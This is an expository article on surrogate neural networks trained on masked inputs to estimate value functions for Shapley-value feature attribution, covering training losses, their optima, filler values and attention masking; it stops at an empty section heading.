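# Surrogate models trained on masked inputs to stand in for a model when features are hidden

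## Why explanations need predictions from partial inputs

In explainable machine learning, a surrogate trained on masked inputs is a neural network that stands in for another model when part of the input is missing. The original model, $f$, makes predictions from a complete list of features. For example, it might use thirteen census variables to predict the probability of a high income, or the pixels of a scan to predict the probability of a tumor. To build the surrogate, $g$, researchers blank out randomly chosen features in ordinary inputs and train $g$ to reproduce $f$'s outputs on the complete versions. They do this because many explanation methods need predictions from partial inputs, which $f$ cannot provide.

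Many explanation methods measure how much a feature matters by removing it and recording how the prediction changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 of them, including the widely used SHAP and LIME. But most models cannot run with a feature removed. A model fitted to thirteen census variables needs a value for each one, so to hide a person's age, we have to replace it with another number. The output is then a prediction for a person of the substituted age.

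The choice of filler can seriously distort an explanation. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes an image classifier that correctly labels a brain scan "tumor". Blacking out patches unrelated to the tumor flips the label to "healthy", even though the tumor is still visible. The errors consistently lean toward "healthy", so averaging over many maskings would not cancel them. An explanation computed from these outputs would treat the irrelevant patches as evidence of a tumor.

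### The value function and the Shapley value

An explanation method has to hide features in combination, because hiding them one at a time can miss redundancy between them, even if the hidden values are filled in perfectly. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate this with the expression "1 OR 1". If either value is hidden alone, the result is still certain to be 1, so a method that removes single features wrongly assigns no importance to either value.

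Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ be the input whose prediction we want to explain, with $d$ features. An observed set $S$ is the set of features left visible, and $x_S$ denotes their values. A value function $v$ assigns each observed set a number $v(S)$, which here is the prediction for this input given only $x_S$. This value equals the model's prediction $f(x)$ when every feature is visible, and some default, usually the average prediction, when none are.

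The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's earnings among its members, turns these numbers into one score per feature:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ joins the observed set $S$. The fraction in front is the share of the $d!$ feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average change in the prediction from revealing feature $i$, taken over all orderings.

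For "1 OR 1", suppose that a hidden value is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With nothing visible, $v$ is 3/4, since three of the four possible inputs give 1. As soon as either value is visible, $v$ is 1. Whichever feature comes first adds 1/4 and the other adds nothing, so over the two possible orders each feature averages 1/8. The scores add up to 1/4, exactly the distance from 3/4 to 1. This property is called efficiency:

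$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = v(\{1,\dots,d\}) - v(\varnothing)$$

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies efficiency and three other conditions: equal credit for interchangeable players, no credit for a player who never changes $v$, and additivity when one adds two games. All four conditions concern $v$ and hold even when $v$ represents missing features badly, though people often cite the proof as a reason to trust Shapley explanations. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, warn against confusing axioms about the game with axioms about the model.

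Exact calculation requires $v$ at all $2^d$ observed sets, about a thousand for ten features and over a billion for thirty, which is impractical for most models. Practical estimators sample observed sets instead, but a single explanation can still take thousands of evaluations, so the amount of computation needed for each $v(S)$ is important.

### Ways to fill the gap

The option that takes the least computation is a fixed baseline, which replaces every hidden feature with a preset value such as zero, the feature's mean or a gray pixel. It needs one call of $f$ per observed set and no training. But someone has to choose the baseline, and that choice can determine the result. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model with an all-zeros baseline. Recoding gender so that the other gender is zero changes that feature's attribution from 0 to −10, even though the person and the model's predictions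 stay the same.

Marginal removal fills the hidden features with values from other rows of the data, drawn without regard to $x_S$, and averages $f$ over many such fillings. For every observed set, it calls $f$ once for each row of a background sample. This is the default in the SHAP software, although *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, defined $v(S)$ as a conditional expectation, the average of $f$ over inputs that share the visible values. Because that average is hard to compute, Lundberg and Lee approximated it by assuming that the features are independent, and the approximation became standard practice. *shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for the conditional version, attributes the continued use of marginal removal to simpler computation and easy-to-use software.

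A generative model can capture the dependence between hidden and visible features, which marginal removal ignores. It learns the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones and samples the hidden values from it. The generative model must be accurate for every possible set of visible features, and $f$ must be run on many samples. But the generative model does not depend on $f$, so one good model of a popular dataset can be used to explain any number of predictors.

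Other approaches learn to predict from $x_S$ directly instead of filling in the hidden values. One is to train a separate model for each observed set, which takes up to $2^d$ training runs. If those models learn from the original labels, they are also different models from $f$, and Chen and colleagues find it unsatisfying to call the result an explanation of $f$. Training them on $f$'s outputs addresses that objection but still requires up to $2^d$ models. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid this training by using TabPFN, a network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets, which takes a table of examples as context and makes predictions without retraining. They still need a prediction for each observed set, and they used only datasets small enough to evaluate all $2^d$ sets.

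We can also train $f$ itself with some features missing, so that it learns to predict without them. Computing each $v(S)$ then takes one call to $f$, and no second network is needed. But this requires control over the training of $f$, so it can't be used for a model that is already trained or one that a company offers only through a web interface.

A surrogate $g$ leaves $f$ unchanged. Training it takes one extra run and requires a set of complete inputs and $f$'s outputs on them, but not the labels or access to the inner workings of $f$. Each $v(S)$ then takes one call of $g$, and at its optimum $g$ returns the same conditional expectation that Lundberg and Lee defined. The drawbacks are that every new original model needs its own surrogate and that any error in $g$ carries over into the explanation.

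Sridhar and colleagues propose a much lighter alternative to a surrogate. They feed masked inputs to a frozen $f$ and train only a linear correction of its outputs, with $f$'s predicted class on the clean input as the target. For a classifier with $m$ classes, the correction has only $m^2 + m$ parameters. Its target is close to a surrogate's, but it takes only $f$'s outputs as input, so it cannot recover evidence in the visible features that those outputs do not reflect.

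### On and off the data manifold

Marginal removal and conditional removal rely on different inputs. Real data usually fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, which researchers call the data manifold. For example, very few of the possible arrangements of black and white pixels look like handwriting.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, illustrate the difference with a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images. They keep some of the digit's pixels and fill in the rest from other images in the collection, as marginal removal requires. Each of their five examples is a splice, with pieces of one digit showing through pieces of another, and nobody would write any of them. These inputs are off-manifold. The original model learned nothing about such images in training, so its outputs on them may be close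 to arbitrary, yet marginal removal averages exactly those outputs. An on-manifold method would fill the hidden pixels only in ways that fit the visible strokes. In symbols, with $\bar S$ for the hidden features:

$$v_{\text{off}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{on}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The two agree when the visible and hidden features are independent, which neighboring pixels certainly are not.

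Frye and colleagues also tested how off-manifold inputs affect explanations. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features agreed, up to some noise. The other 1% were outliers, in which the first five features contradicted the remaining fifteen. An outlier detector classified every point correctly, and a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest Shapley values to the first five features. Off-manifold explanations failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. On-manifold explanations failed far less often. The off-manifold failures occur because splicing two points together makes features contradict each other, which creates new outliers. This example is close to a worst case for splicing, since the detector's only task is to detect broken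 correlations, and the error rates would not carry over to ordinary data. Researchers still disagree about whether conditional removal is the right choice in general.

Computing $v_{\text{on}}$ directly from the data rarely works. It requires averaging $f$ over all the rows that match $x_S$, and with continuous features the only match may be the input itself. Chen and colleagues give the example of conditioning on a height of 5.879 feet. Frye and colleagues did compute it this way for a survey of drug use, which has ten yes-or-no features and many exact matches. For most other data, one has to fit a model to estimate $v_{\text{on}}$. A surrogate $g$ is convenient because its training calls $f$ only on complete, real inputs. Masked inputs go only to $g$, which is trained on them.

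### Where the idea came from

In the oldest version of the idea, Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja (*Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values*, 2009) retrained the classifier on each subset of the features and compared the predictions. A year later, Štrumbelj and Kononenko replaced retraining with averaging over random values for the hidden features and sampled the feature orderings, which made the method usable on more than a handful of features.

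Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) used a single network for many observed sets in *Learning to Explain*, but their aim was to find the $k$ features of an input that carry the most information about $f$'s output. To score a selection, their method, L2X, needed the distribution of that output given only the selected features, and there are $\binom{d}{k}$ possible selections. They replaced these distributions with one neural network, which receives the input with every unselected feature set to zero and learns to match $f$'s class probabilities. They trained it jointly with the network that selects the features, so its training inputs were the selections that network tended to make.

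Frye and colleagues removed the selector. They drew observed sets at random, with the probabilities that appear as weights in the Shapley formula, and trained $g$ to minimize the squared error between $g(x_S)$ and $f(x)$. A network trained this way learns the value function for all observed sets at once. On the drug survey, they also followed the 2009 method by training a separate random forest for each of the $2^{10}$ feature sets. The Shapley values they computed from the forests' accuracies agreed with the on-manifold explanation of one fixed forest. They expect such agreement when the original model $f$ is close to the best possible predictor, and it should weaken as $f$ gets worse.

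Later work reused the surrogate. *FastSHAP* (2021), a method for training a network to output Shapley values directly, uses one as its default value function, and *FW-Shapley* (2025) does the same for a wider family of attribution scores.

### Two senses of "surrogate"

In this field, "surrogate" also has an older and better-known meaning, a simple model fitted to $f$'s behavior near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which uses such a model to explain a single prediction, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME perturbs the input many times, records $f$'s outputs, and fits a linear model with only a few features, giving more weight to perturbations close to the original. In the paper's illustration, the explanation shows a doctor that sneezing and a headache counted toward a diagnosis of flu and the absence of fatigue counted against it. Chen and colleagues use "surrogate"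 in both senses in their 2022 survey.

LIME fits a new linear model for every prediction, and that model is itself the explanation, so it has to be readable. A masked-input surrogate only supplies $v(S)$ to another method, so it can be, and typically is, a neural network as opaque as $f$. A single surrogate covers the whole dataset. The other method could even be LIME, which has the same missing-input problem on images because it needs predictions with whole regions grayed out.

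Some recent papers use "surrogate" for models that come after the value function. *ShaplEIG* (2026) uses it for a model fitted to values of $v(S)$ already computed for some observed sets, to estimate Shapley values from fewer evaluations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) also uses it for amortized explainers, which are networks that output attributions in a single forward pass. Olsen and Christensen use it for models trained on masked inputs, though they note in a footnote that "amortized regression" might be more accurate.

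## The training objective and what its optimum means

Training a surrogate is ordinary supervised learning, except that the original model's outputs take the place of labels. The loop has six steps:

1. Draw a complete row $x$ from the data.
2. Run $f$ on it and record the output $f(x)$.
3. Draw an observed set $S$ at random, without looking at $x$.
4. Hide the features outside $S$ and run $g$ on the masked row to get $g(x_S)$.
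5. Compute a loss that penalizes the difference between $g(x_S)$ and $f(x)$.
6. Adjust the weights of $g$ to reduce the loss, leave $f$ unchanged, and start again.

In practice, each step processes a batch of rows. Because $f(x)$ does not depend on the mask, one call of $f$ per row is enough, and its output can be reused as the target for many masked versions of that row. In Olsen and Christensen's three-feature example, each row becomes six masked rows with the same target, one for every observed set except the empty and full sets. The number of copies roughly doubles with each added feature, so larger inputs require sampling the observed sets.

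In symbols, training looks for the $g$ that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\ell\bigl(f(X),\, g(X_S)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss function. The target depends on every feature and $g$ receives only some of them, so $g$ usually cannot match it. Two rows with the same visible values but different hidden ones give $g$ the same input and, often, different targets. The best output is a compromise between those targets, and the choice of $\ell$ determines which compromise.

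### A two-feature example

Suppose two binary features are each 1 half the time and agree in 90% of rows, and the original model returns the first feature, $f(x) = x_1$. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) uses this example with a general probability of agreement. We want to explain the prediction for the row $(1, 1)$.

With nothing visible, the average prediction is 0.5. With $x_1$ visible, the prediction is certain to be 1, whether or not $x_2$ is visible too. The interesting case is when only $x_2$ is visible. Among rows with $x_2 = 1$, 90% also have $x_1 = 1$, so the average prediction is 0.9. The value function is therefore

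$$v(\varnothing) = 0.5,\quad v(\{1\}) = 1,\quad v(\{2\}) = 0.9,\quad v(\{1,2\}) = 1.$$

The features can be revealed in two orders. If $x_1$ comes first, it adds 0.5 and $x_2$ adds nothing. If $x_2$ comes first, it adds 0.4 and $x_1$ adds the remaining 0.1. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.30 for $x_1$ and 0.20 for $x_2$, which add up to 0.5, as efficiency requires. The model never uses $x_2$, so its 0.20 comes entirely from its correlation with $x_1$, and researchers disagree about whether an explanation should include that contribution.

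Training $g$ doesn't require calculating the 0.9. Whenever the loop hides $x_1$ in a row with $x_2 = 1$, $g$ receives the same input, and the target is 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. If $g$ currently outputs $c$, then under squared error each target pulls $c$ toward itself in proportion to the distance between them. The average upward pull is proportional to $0.9(1-c)$ and the average downward pull to $0.1c$, and these balance at $c = 0.9$.

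### The optimum under squared error

The same thing happens for any data and any $f$. Fix an observed set and the visible values $x_S$, and let $m = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ be the conditional expectation. If $g$ outputs $c$ for this input, we can write its error as

$$f(X) - c = \bigl(f(X) - m\bigr) + (m - c).$$

Now square both sides and average over all the inputs that share $x_S$. The cross term is $2(m-c)$ times the average of $f(X) - m$, and that average is zero because $m$ is the mean. What remains is

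$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-c)^2 \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] = (c-m)^2 + \operatorname{Var}\bigl(f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr).$$

Only $(c-m)^2$ depends on $c$, and it is smallest at $c = m$. In the example, with only $x_2 = 1$ visible, the expected loss is $(c-0.9)^2 + 0.09$. This is 0.10 for an output of 1 and 0.25 for an output of 0.5, and it reaches its minimum of 0.09 at an output of 0.9.

Averaging over inputs and observed sets gives the whole training loss:

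$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(g(X_S) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S]\bigr)^2\Bigr]}_{\text{distance from the value function}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(f(X)\mid X_S)\bigr]}_{\text{loss floor}}$$

Frye and colleagues introduced this squared error to evaluate their generative model, since the true value function would minimize it. They then used it as the loss for training a surrogate.

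### The loss floor

The loss floor is what even a perfect surrogate incurs, because $x_S$ does not determine $f(x)$. In the example, $f$ has variance 0.25 when nothing is visible and 0.09 when only $x_2$ is visible. It has none when $x_1$ is visible. If the loop draws the four observed sets equally often, the floor is

$$\frac{0.25 + 0 + 0.09 + 0}{4} = 0.085.$$

So a surrogate with a loss of 0.085 is perfect, and one with a loss of 0.10 has a mean squared distance of only 0.015 from the value function. Without knowing the floor, we could not tell whether a loss of 0.10 meant a distance of 0.015 or 0.10. The floor is usually unknown, because calculating it requires the conditional distributions that the surrogate was meant to avoid. Frye and colleagues could calculate it for their drug survey, where it was 0.0436, but not for their other three datasets. As *shapr* notes, the squared error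 can therefore rank estimators but cannot show how close the best one is to the optimum. The ranking is valid because, when two surrogates of the same $f$ are evaluated on the same data with the same mask distribution, the floor cancels, and the difference between their expected losses equals the difference in their mean squared distance from $v$.

The mask distribution has to be the same because the floor depends on it. If the loop drew only the sets $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$, the floor in the example would fall from 0.085 to 0.045, though the best possible outputs for those sets would not change.

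A training loss below the floor is a sign of overfitting. With continuous features, most values of $x_S$ occur in only one training row and so have only one target. A large network can then memorize each row's output, and its training loss falls below the floor while its outputs on new rows get worse. A surrogate that generalizes gives similar outputs for similar inputs, and so averages over rows that nearly match. Only the loss on held-out rows can distinguish memorization from generalization, and Frye and colleagues used such rows to choose the network's size and learning rate.

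### The optimum under KL divergence

For classifiers, whose output is a list of probabilities, researchers often replace squared error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p_y \log\frac{p_y}{q_y}.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ is never negative, and it is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are equal. *FastSHAP* trains its surrogate by minimizing $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_S))$. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) use the same loss in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*. Their method, ViT Shapley, explains image classifiers that process a picture as a grid of patches, usually 196. They make the surrogate by fine-tuning an existing classifier on images with missing patches.

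The derivation again works by inserting the mean. Let $m_y$ be the average probability that $f$ gives to class $y$ among inputs that share $x_S$, and let $q$ be the output of $g$. Then

$$\log\frac{f_y(X)}{q_y} = \log\frac{f_y(X)}{m_y} + \log\frac{m_y}{q_y}.$$

Multiply by $f_y(X)$, sum over the classes, and average over the inputs that share $x_S$. The ratio $m_y/q_y$ is the same for all of them, so the averaging simply turns the $f_y(X)$ in front of it into $m_y$. The result is

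$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f(X)\,\|\,q) \mid x_S\bigr] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(m\,\|\,q) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f(X)\,\|\,m) \mid x_S\bigr].$$

Only $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(m\,\|\,q)$ depends on $g$, and it is zero exactly when $q = m$. So the optimum is again the average prediction given the visible features, and the remainder is the new minimum loss. In the two-feature example, the optimal output for $x_2 = 1$ is still 0.9. The minimum loss, in natural logarithms, is 0.693 with nothing visible and 0.325 with only $x_2$ visible, and its average over the four sets of visible features is 0.255.

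*Explaining by Removing* (Covert et al.) gives the result for cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of $f(x)$, which measures how undecided $f$ is on the complete input. This entropy does not depend on $g$, so training proceeds identically under either loss, but the minimum cross-entropy is higher and the two losses' values are not comparable.

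The same paper also shows that if a class is drawn at random with the probabilities in $f(X)$, the KL floor for an observed set is the information that the hidden features carry about that class beyond what the visible ones provide. This holds however well or badly $f$ classifies.

The two losses share an optimum because both are Bregman divergences, a family of losses each built from a convex function. *A Cramér-Rao Type Bound for Bayesian Risk with Bregman Loss* (2020) reviews the general identity that, for every loss in the family, the expected loss is the expected loss of predicting the mean plus the divergence between the mean and the actual prediction. The mean is therefore always the unique minimizer. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) uses the name "Bregman information" for the smallest achievable average loss, which here is the loss floor for one observed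 set. Conversely, if the mean is the unique best prediction for every possible distribution under a smooth loss, that loss must be a Bregman divergence.

### When training reaches the optimum

These derivations optimize the output of $g$ separately for each observed set. This is valid if $g$ is flexible enough, because the training loss is a sum of one regression loss per observed set, weighted by the probability of drawing that set. A network that can minimize all these losses at once does not have to trade one off against another. So the mask distribution does not affect the optimum, as *FastSHAP* points out, provided that every observed set has a positive probability.

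A set with zero probability contributes nothing to the loss, so $g$'s output for it could be anything. All Shapley explanations need $v(\varnothing)$, but it can be computed without a surrogate, as the mean of $f$ over the data. The full set doesn't need a surrogate either, because $v$ equals $f(x)$ when every feature is visible.

Real networks have limited capacity and finite data, so the weights do matter in practice, because they determine which observed sets get the smallest errors. Taufiq and colleagues say that training $g$ is even harder than training $f$, while Covert and colleagues find the surrogate's objective far simpler than that of a generative model of the hidden features. These claims are compatible. A surrogate has to predict from any of $2^d$ sets of features, while $f$ predicts from only one. But the surrogate only has to output a prediction, while a generative model has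 to produce whole plausible inputs. According to *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023), the accuracy of any such regression depends on the form of $f$, the flexibility of the regression model and the optimization routine.

The remaining condition is that the loop must draw masks independently of $x$. The derivation averaged $f$ over all inputs that share $x_S$, which is correct only if the choice of $S$ carries no information about the hidden values. Suppose that in the two-feature example the loop shows only $x_2$ when $x_1 = 1$, and shows nothing when $x_1 = 0$. The mask now reveals $x_1$. The surrogate will learn to output 1 whenever $x_2$ is visible, even if $x_2 = 0$, and to output 0 when nothing is visible. Its training loss will be zero, but the correct values are 0.9 for $x_2 = 1$, 0.1 for $x_2 = 0$ and 0.5 for the empty set, so the training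 loss does not show these errors.

This problem affects L2X, the feature selector that trains its prediction network on its own selections. Those selections depend on $x$, so they can carry information about the hidden features. Covert and colleagues conclude that L2X may not approximate the conditional expectation, and they raise the same concern about INVASE, a selector that trains on labels. A later method, REAL-X, avoids this leak by drawing the training masks at random.

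Even a perfect surrogate averages over the population that supplied its training rows. If features correlate differently among the people whose predictions we want to explain, the conditional expectations will differ, even though $f$ is the same.

### Losses and output scales that change the target

Other training choices can look like implementation details but lead to a different value function. With absolute error, for example, each target's gradient has the same size regardless of its distance from the output, so the optimum is the median, where half of the targets lie on either side. In the two-feature example, the median of $f$ given $x_2 = 1$ is 1. With nothing visible, any output from 0 to 1 is equally good, so we use 0.5. The value function is now 0.5 with nothing visible and 1 for every other subset, which gives both features a Shapley value of 0.25. The feature that $f$ ignores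 now gets as much credit as the one it uses, even though the model is the same and the surrogate is optimal for its loss.

The scale of the output also matters. Many classifiers compute a logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, before converting it to a probability $p$, and it might seem harmless to match logits instead of probabilities. But the average of the logits is not the logit of the average. To get finite logits, change the example so that $f$ returns 0.99 when $x_1 = 1$ and 0.01 when $x_1 = 0$. Given only $x_2 = 1$:

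| What $g$ minimizes | What it learns | As a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error or KL divergence on probabilities | Mean probability | 0.892 |
| Squared error on logits | Mean logit (3.68) | 0.975 |
| Absolute error on probabilities | Median probability | 0.99 |

Averaging logits gives more weight to confident predictions, since raising a prediction from 0.99 to 0.999 changes the logit by about 2.3 but the probability by less than 0.01. Minimizing the reversed KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,f)$, also gives the mean logit when there are two classes.

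The mean logit is also a conditional expectation, but of a different output of $f$, and someone who wants to explain log-odds may have good reason to choose it. One can also average the probabilities first and then take the logit, as the general definition of $v$ in *FastSHAP* allows. In the example, this gives 2.11, while the mean logit is 3.68. Explanations on a "logit scale" can therefore come from two different value functions.

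A similar problem arises when $f$ returns only its predicted class, as some commercial services do. A surrogate trained on those classes with cross-entropy learns how often $f$ predicts each class given $x_S$. If $f$ gives a class a probability of 0.6 on every input that shares $x_S$, the average probability is 0.6, but the surrogate's optimal output is 1 because $f$ predicts that class every time.

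### Learning from the model or from the labels

Training one network to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation, and a masked-input surrogate is a case of it. We could instead run the same loop with the true label $y$ as the target. With cross-entropy, the optimum would then be $p(y \mid x_S)$, the actual probability of the label given the visible features. The two targets are

$$\text{distillation: } \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S], \qquad \text{labels: } p(y \mid X_S = x_S).$$

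If $f(x)$ equals the true probability $p(y \mid x)$ for every input, distillation and label training have the same target for every observed set, because averaging $p(y \mid x)$ over the hidden features gives $p(y \mid x_S)$. If $f$ is wrong, the targets differ when all the features are visible, since the target is then $f(x)$ for distillation and $p(y \mid x)$ for label training. They may still match for smaller observed sets, because the errors of $f$ can cancel in the average.

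Return to $f(x) = x_1$ and consider two possible truths about the label. In one, the label is 1 with probability 0.8 when $x_1 = 1$ and with probability 0.2 when $x_1 = 0$, so $f$ relies on the right feature but is overconfident. In the other, the label always equals $x_2$. Then $f$ relies on the wrong feature, yet it is still correct 90% of the time because the features usually agree. These are the optimal outputs and Shapley values for the row $(1,1)$:

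| | Distilled from $f$ | Labels, $f$ overconfident | Labels, $y = x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only $x_1$ visible | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Only $x_2$ visible | 0.9 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Both visible | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.30 |

When $f$ is overconfident, switching to labels shrinks both scores by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. But the ranking reverses when $f$ relies on the wrong feature. The label-trained model's scores then reasonably describe which feature predicts the outcome, but they would not show a developer that $f$ relies on the wrong one.

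Distillation targets are also less noisy than labels. Suppose we correct the overconfident $f$ so that it returns 0.8 and 0.2. Both methods then have the same optimum, but the minimum squared error is 0.031 for distillation and 0.191 for labels. The gap of 0.16 is the variance of the label when both features are visible. A surrogate trained on labels has to average out this noise as well as the variation from the hidden features, so it typically needs more data to reach the same accuracy.

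Training on labels makes more sense when the masked-input model is itself the model we want to explain. ViT Shapley allows for this when the classifier was trained with random masking. But the classifier's output for a partial image is its estimate of $p(y \mid x_S)$, which is guaranteed to equal the average of its full-image predictions only if the classifier is optimal. If it makes systematic errors on complete images, evaluating it directly on masked images and distilling a surrogate from it can still give different value functions.

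## How hidden features are represented and masks are drawn

Most networks have a fixed number of inputs, one per feature, so the inputs for hidden features have to contain something, even though the notation $g(x_S)$ shows only the visible values. These placeholders must distinguish hidden features from visible ones, so that the masked row determines both $S$ and $x_S$. The optimal output is then still the conditional expectation. Without that distinction, two different combinations of $S$ and $x_S$ can produce the same input, and the surrogate has to give both the same output.

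### Filler values and indicators

Frye and colleagues replace every hidden feature with −1 because that value never occurs in their data. In the drug survey, for example, every answer is 0 or 1, so −1 can only mean a hidden answer. *FastSHAP* also uses a value outside the range of the data.

Zero is a more obvious filler, but it is ambiguous if a visible feature can also be zero. In the earlier example, two binary features agree in 90% of rows and $f(x) = x_1$. If 0 also marks a hidden feature, the input $(0, 1)$ could be a complete row with $x_1 = 0$, for which the correct output is 0, or a row with $x_1$ hidden, for which the correct output is 0.9. If the training loop draws the four possible sets of visible features equally often, the second case is ten times as common as the first, and the best single output under squared error is 0.82. The input $(0, 0)$ has four possible meanings, and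 its best single output is 0.22, although the correct output when both features are hidden is 0.5.

With these outputs, the Shapley values for the row $(1,1)$ are 0.48 and 0.30 instead of 0.30 and 0.20. More training would not help, since the surrogate is already optimal for the inputs it receives. Replacing its output for the empty set with the true average of 0.5 reduces the error but still gives 0.34 and 0.16.

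*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* keeps the zeros and adds one extra input per feature, a mask indicator that is 1 if the feature is hidden and 0 if it is visible. With three features and only the second hidden, the surrogate receives

$$(x_1,\; 0,\; x_3,\; 0,\; 1,\; 0).$$

This doubles the number of inputs but removes the ambiguity. The result is an ordinary table row, so the surrogate can be a random forest or any other regression model instead of a neural network. The study's own neural surrogate uses indicators, but it also differs from Frye and colleagues' version in mask distribution and architecture, so its accuracy does not show how much the indicators contribute.

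A visible continuous feature is almost never exactly zero, so a flexible enough model could in principle treat an exact zero, or any other constant, as "hidden". But the correct output can jump at that constant. Suppose $f(x) = x_1^2$ and $x_1$ is standardized to mean 0 and variance 1. If $x_1$ is hidden, the correct output is the average of $x_1^2$, which is 1. If $x_1$ is visible and equals 0.001, the correct output is almost 0. A surrogate with zero filling would have to output 1 at exactly zero and nearly 0 on either side, but neural networks normally compute continuous functions and can only approximate such a spike. With an indicator $r$ that is 1 when $x_1$ is hidden and 0 otherwise, the correct surrogate is $x_1^2 + r$.

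Richman and Wüthrich (2023), in *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, avoid this jump by taking the constants from a row $m$ in the data whose prediction is within 0.1% of the average prediction. A hidden feature $j$ gets the value $m_j$. If several rows qualify, they use the one closest to zero on the standardized scale. The network they explain predicts how often French drivers file insurance claims. A fully masked row then equals $m$, and its correct output is the average prediction. If a complete row happens to equal $m$, its correct output is $f(m)$, which is nearly the same. In the example with $f(x) = x_1^2$, the constant would be close to 1 or −1, and the spike would disappear.

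This condition does not resolve the ambiguity for partly masked rows. Let $f(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ with independent standardized features, so the average prediction is 2. The row $m = (\sqrt{2}, 0)$ meets the condition. Suppose $x_2 = 3$. If $x_1$ is hidden, the correct output is $1 + 9 = 10$. If $x_1$ is visible and equals $\sqrt{2}$, the correct output is $2 + 9 = 11$. Both cases produce the input $(\sqrt{2}, 3)$.

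Even so, Richman and Wüthrich got better models with this filler than with a remote one, such as 2 for every standardized feature. They see no theoretical difference between the two for large networks, but found networks harder to fit with the remote filler. They suspect this is because the network then has to model the average prediction separately from $f$, instead of finding it within $f$. However, a standardized feature can equal 2, so 2 is a less distinctive filler than Frye and colleagues' −1.

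Categorical features are simpler, because "hidden" can be one more category. Richman and Wüthrich represent each vehicle brand and region by a short vector of learned numbers, and add a vector for "hidden" that starts at zero and changes during training like the others.

### Attention masking

Transformers can leave out hidden features without any filler. A vision transformer represents each image patch by a vector, called a token. In its self-attention layers, every token collects information from the others by taking a weighted average. Each layer computes three matrices from the tokens, the queries $Q$, the keys $K$ and the values $V$, and combines them as

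$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{h}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV,$$

where $h$ is the length of a key vector. The entry of $A$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$. The softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides them by their sum, so the weights in a row add up to 1.

To hide patches, Covert and colleagues change the scores before the softmax:

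$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top - (1 - M)\cdot\infty}{\sqrt{h}}\right).$$

Every row of $M$ is the same, with 1 for each visible patch and 0 for each hidden one. The score of a hidden patch becomes $-\infty$ (in practice, a large negative number), and its exponential is zero. Hidden patches therefore get zero weight from every token, and the weights on the visible patches still add up to 1. For example, three patches with equal scores each have a weight of 1/3, and hiding one raises the other two to 1/2. If we instead set the hidden patch's weight to zero after the softmax, the other two would stay at 1/3 and the output would shrink.

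Information from hidden patches cannot reach the visible tokens in later layers either. After the first attention layer, the visible tokens contain nothing from the hidden ones. The transformer's other operations, the fully connected layers and the normalization, process each token separately. The visible tokens therefore enter the second attention layer independent of the hidden patches, and its mask keeps them that way. The same argument applies to every later layer. The hidden tokens remain in the computation because images are easier to process together if they all have the same number of tokens.

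The prediction usually comes from an extra token, the class token, which is always visible. Some transformers average the tokens instead, and the average must then exclude the hidden ones.

### Removing patches from images

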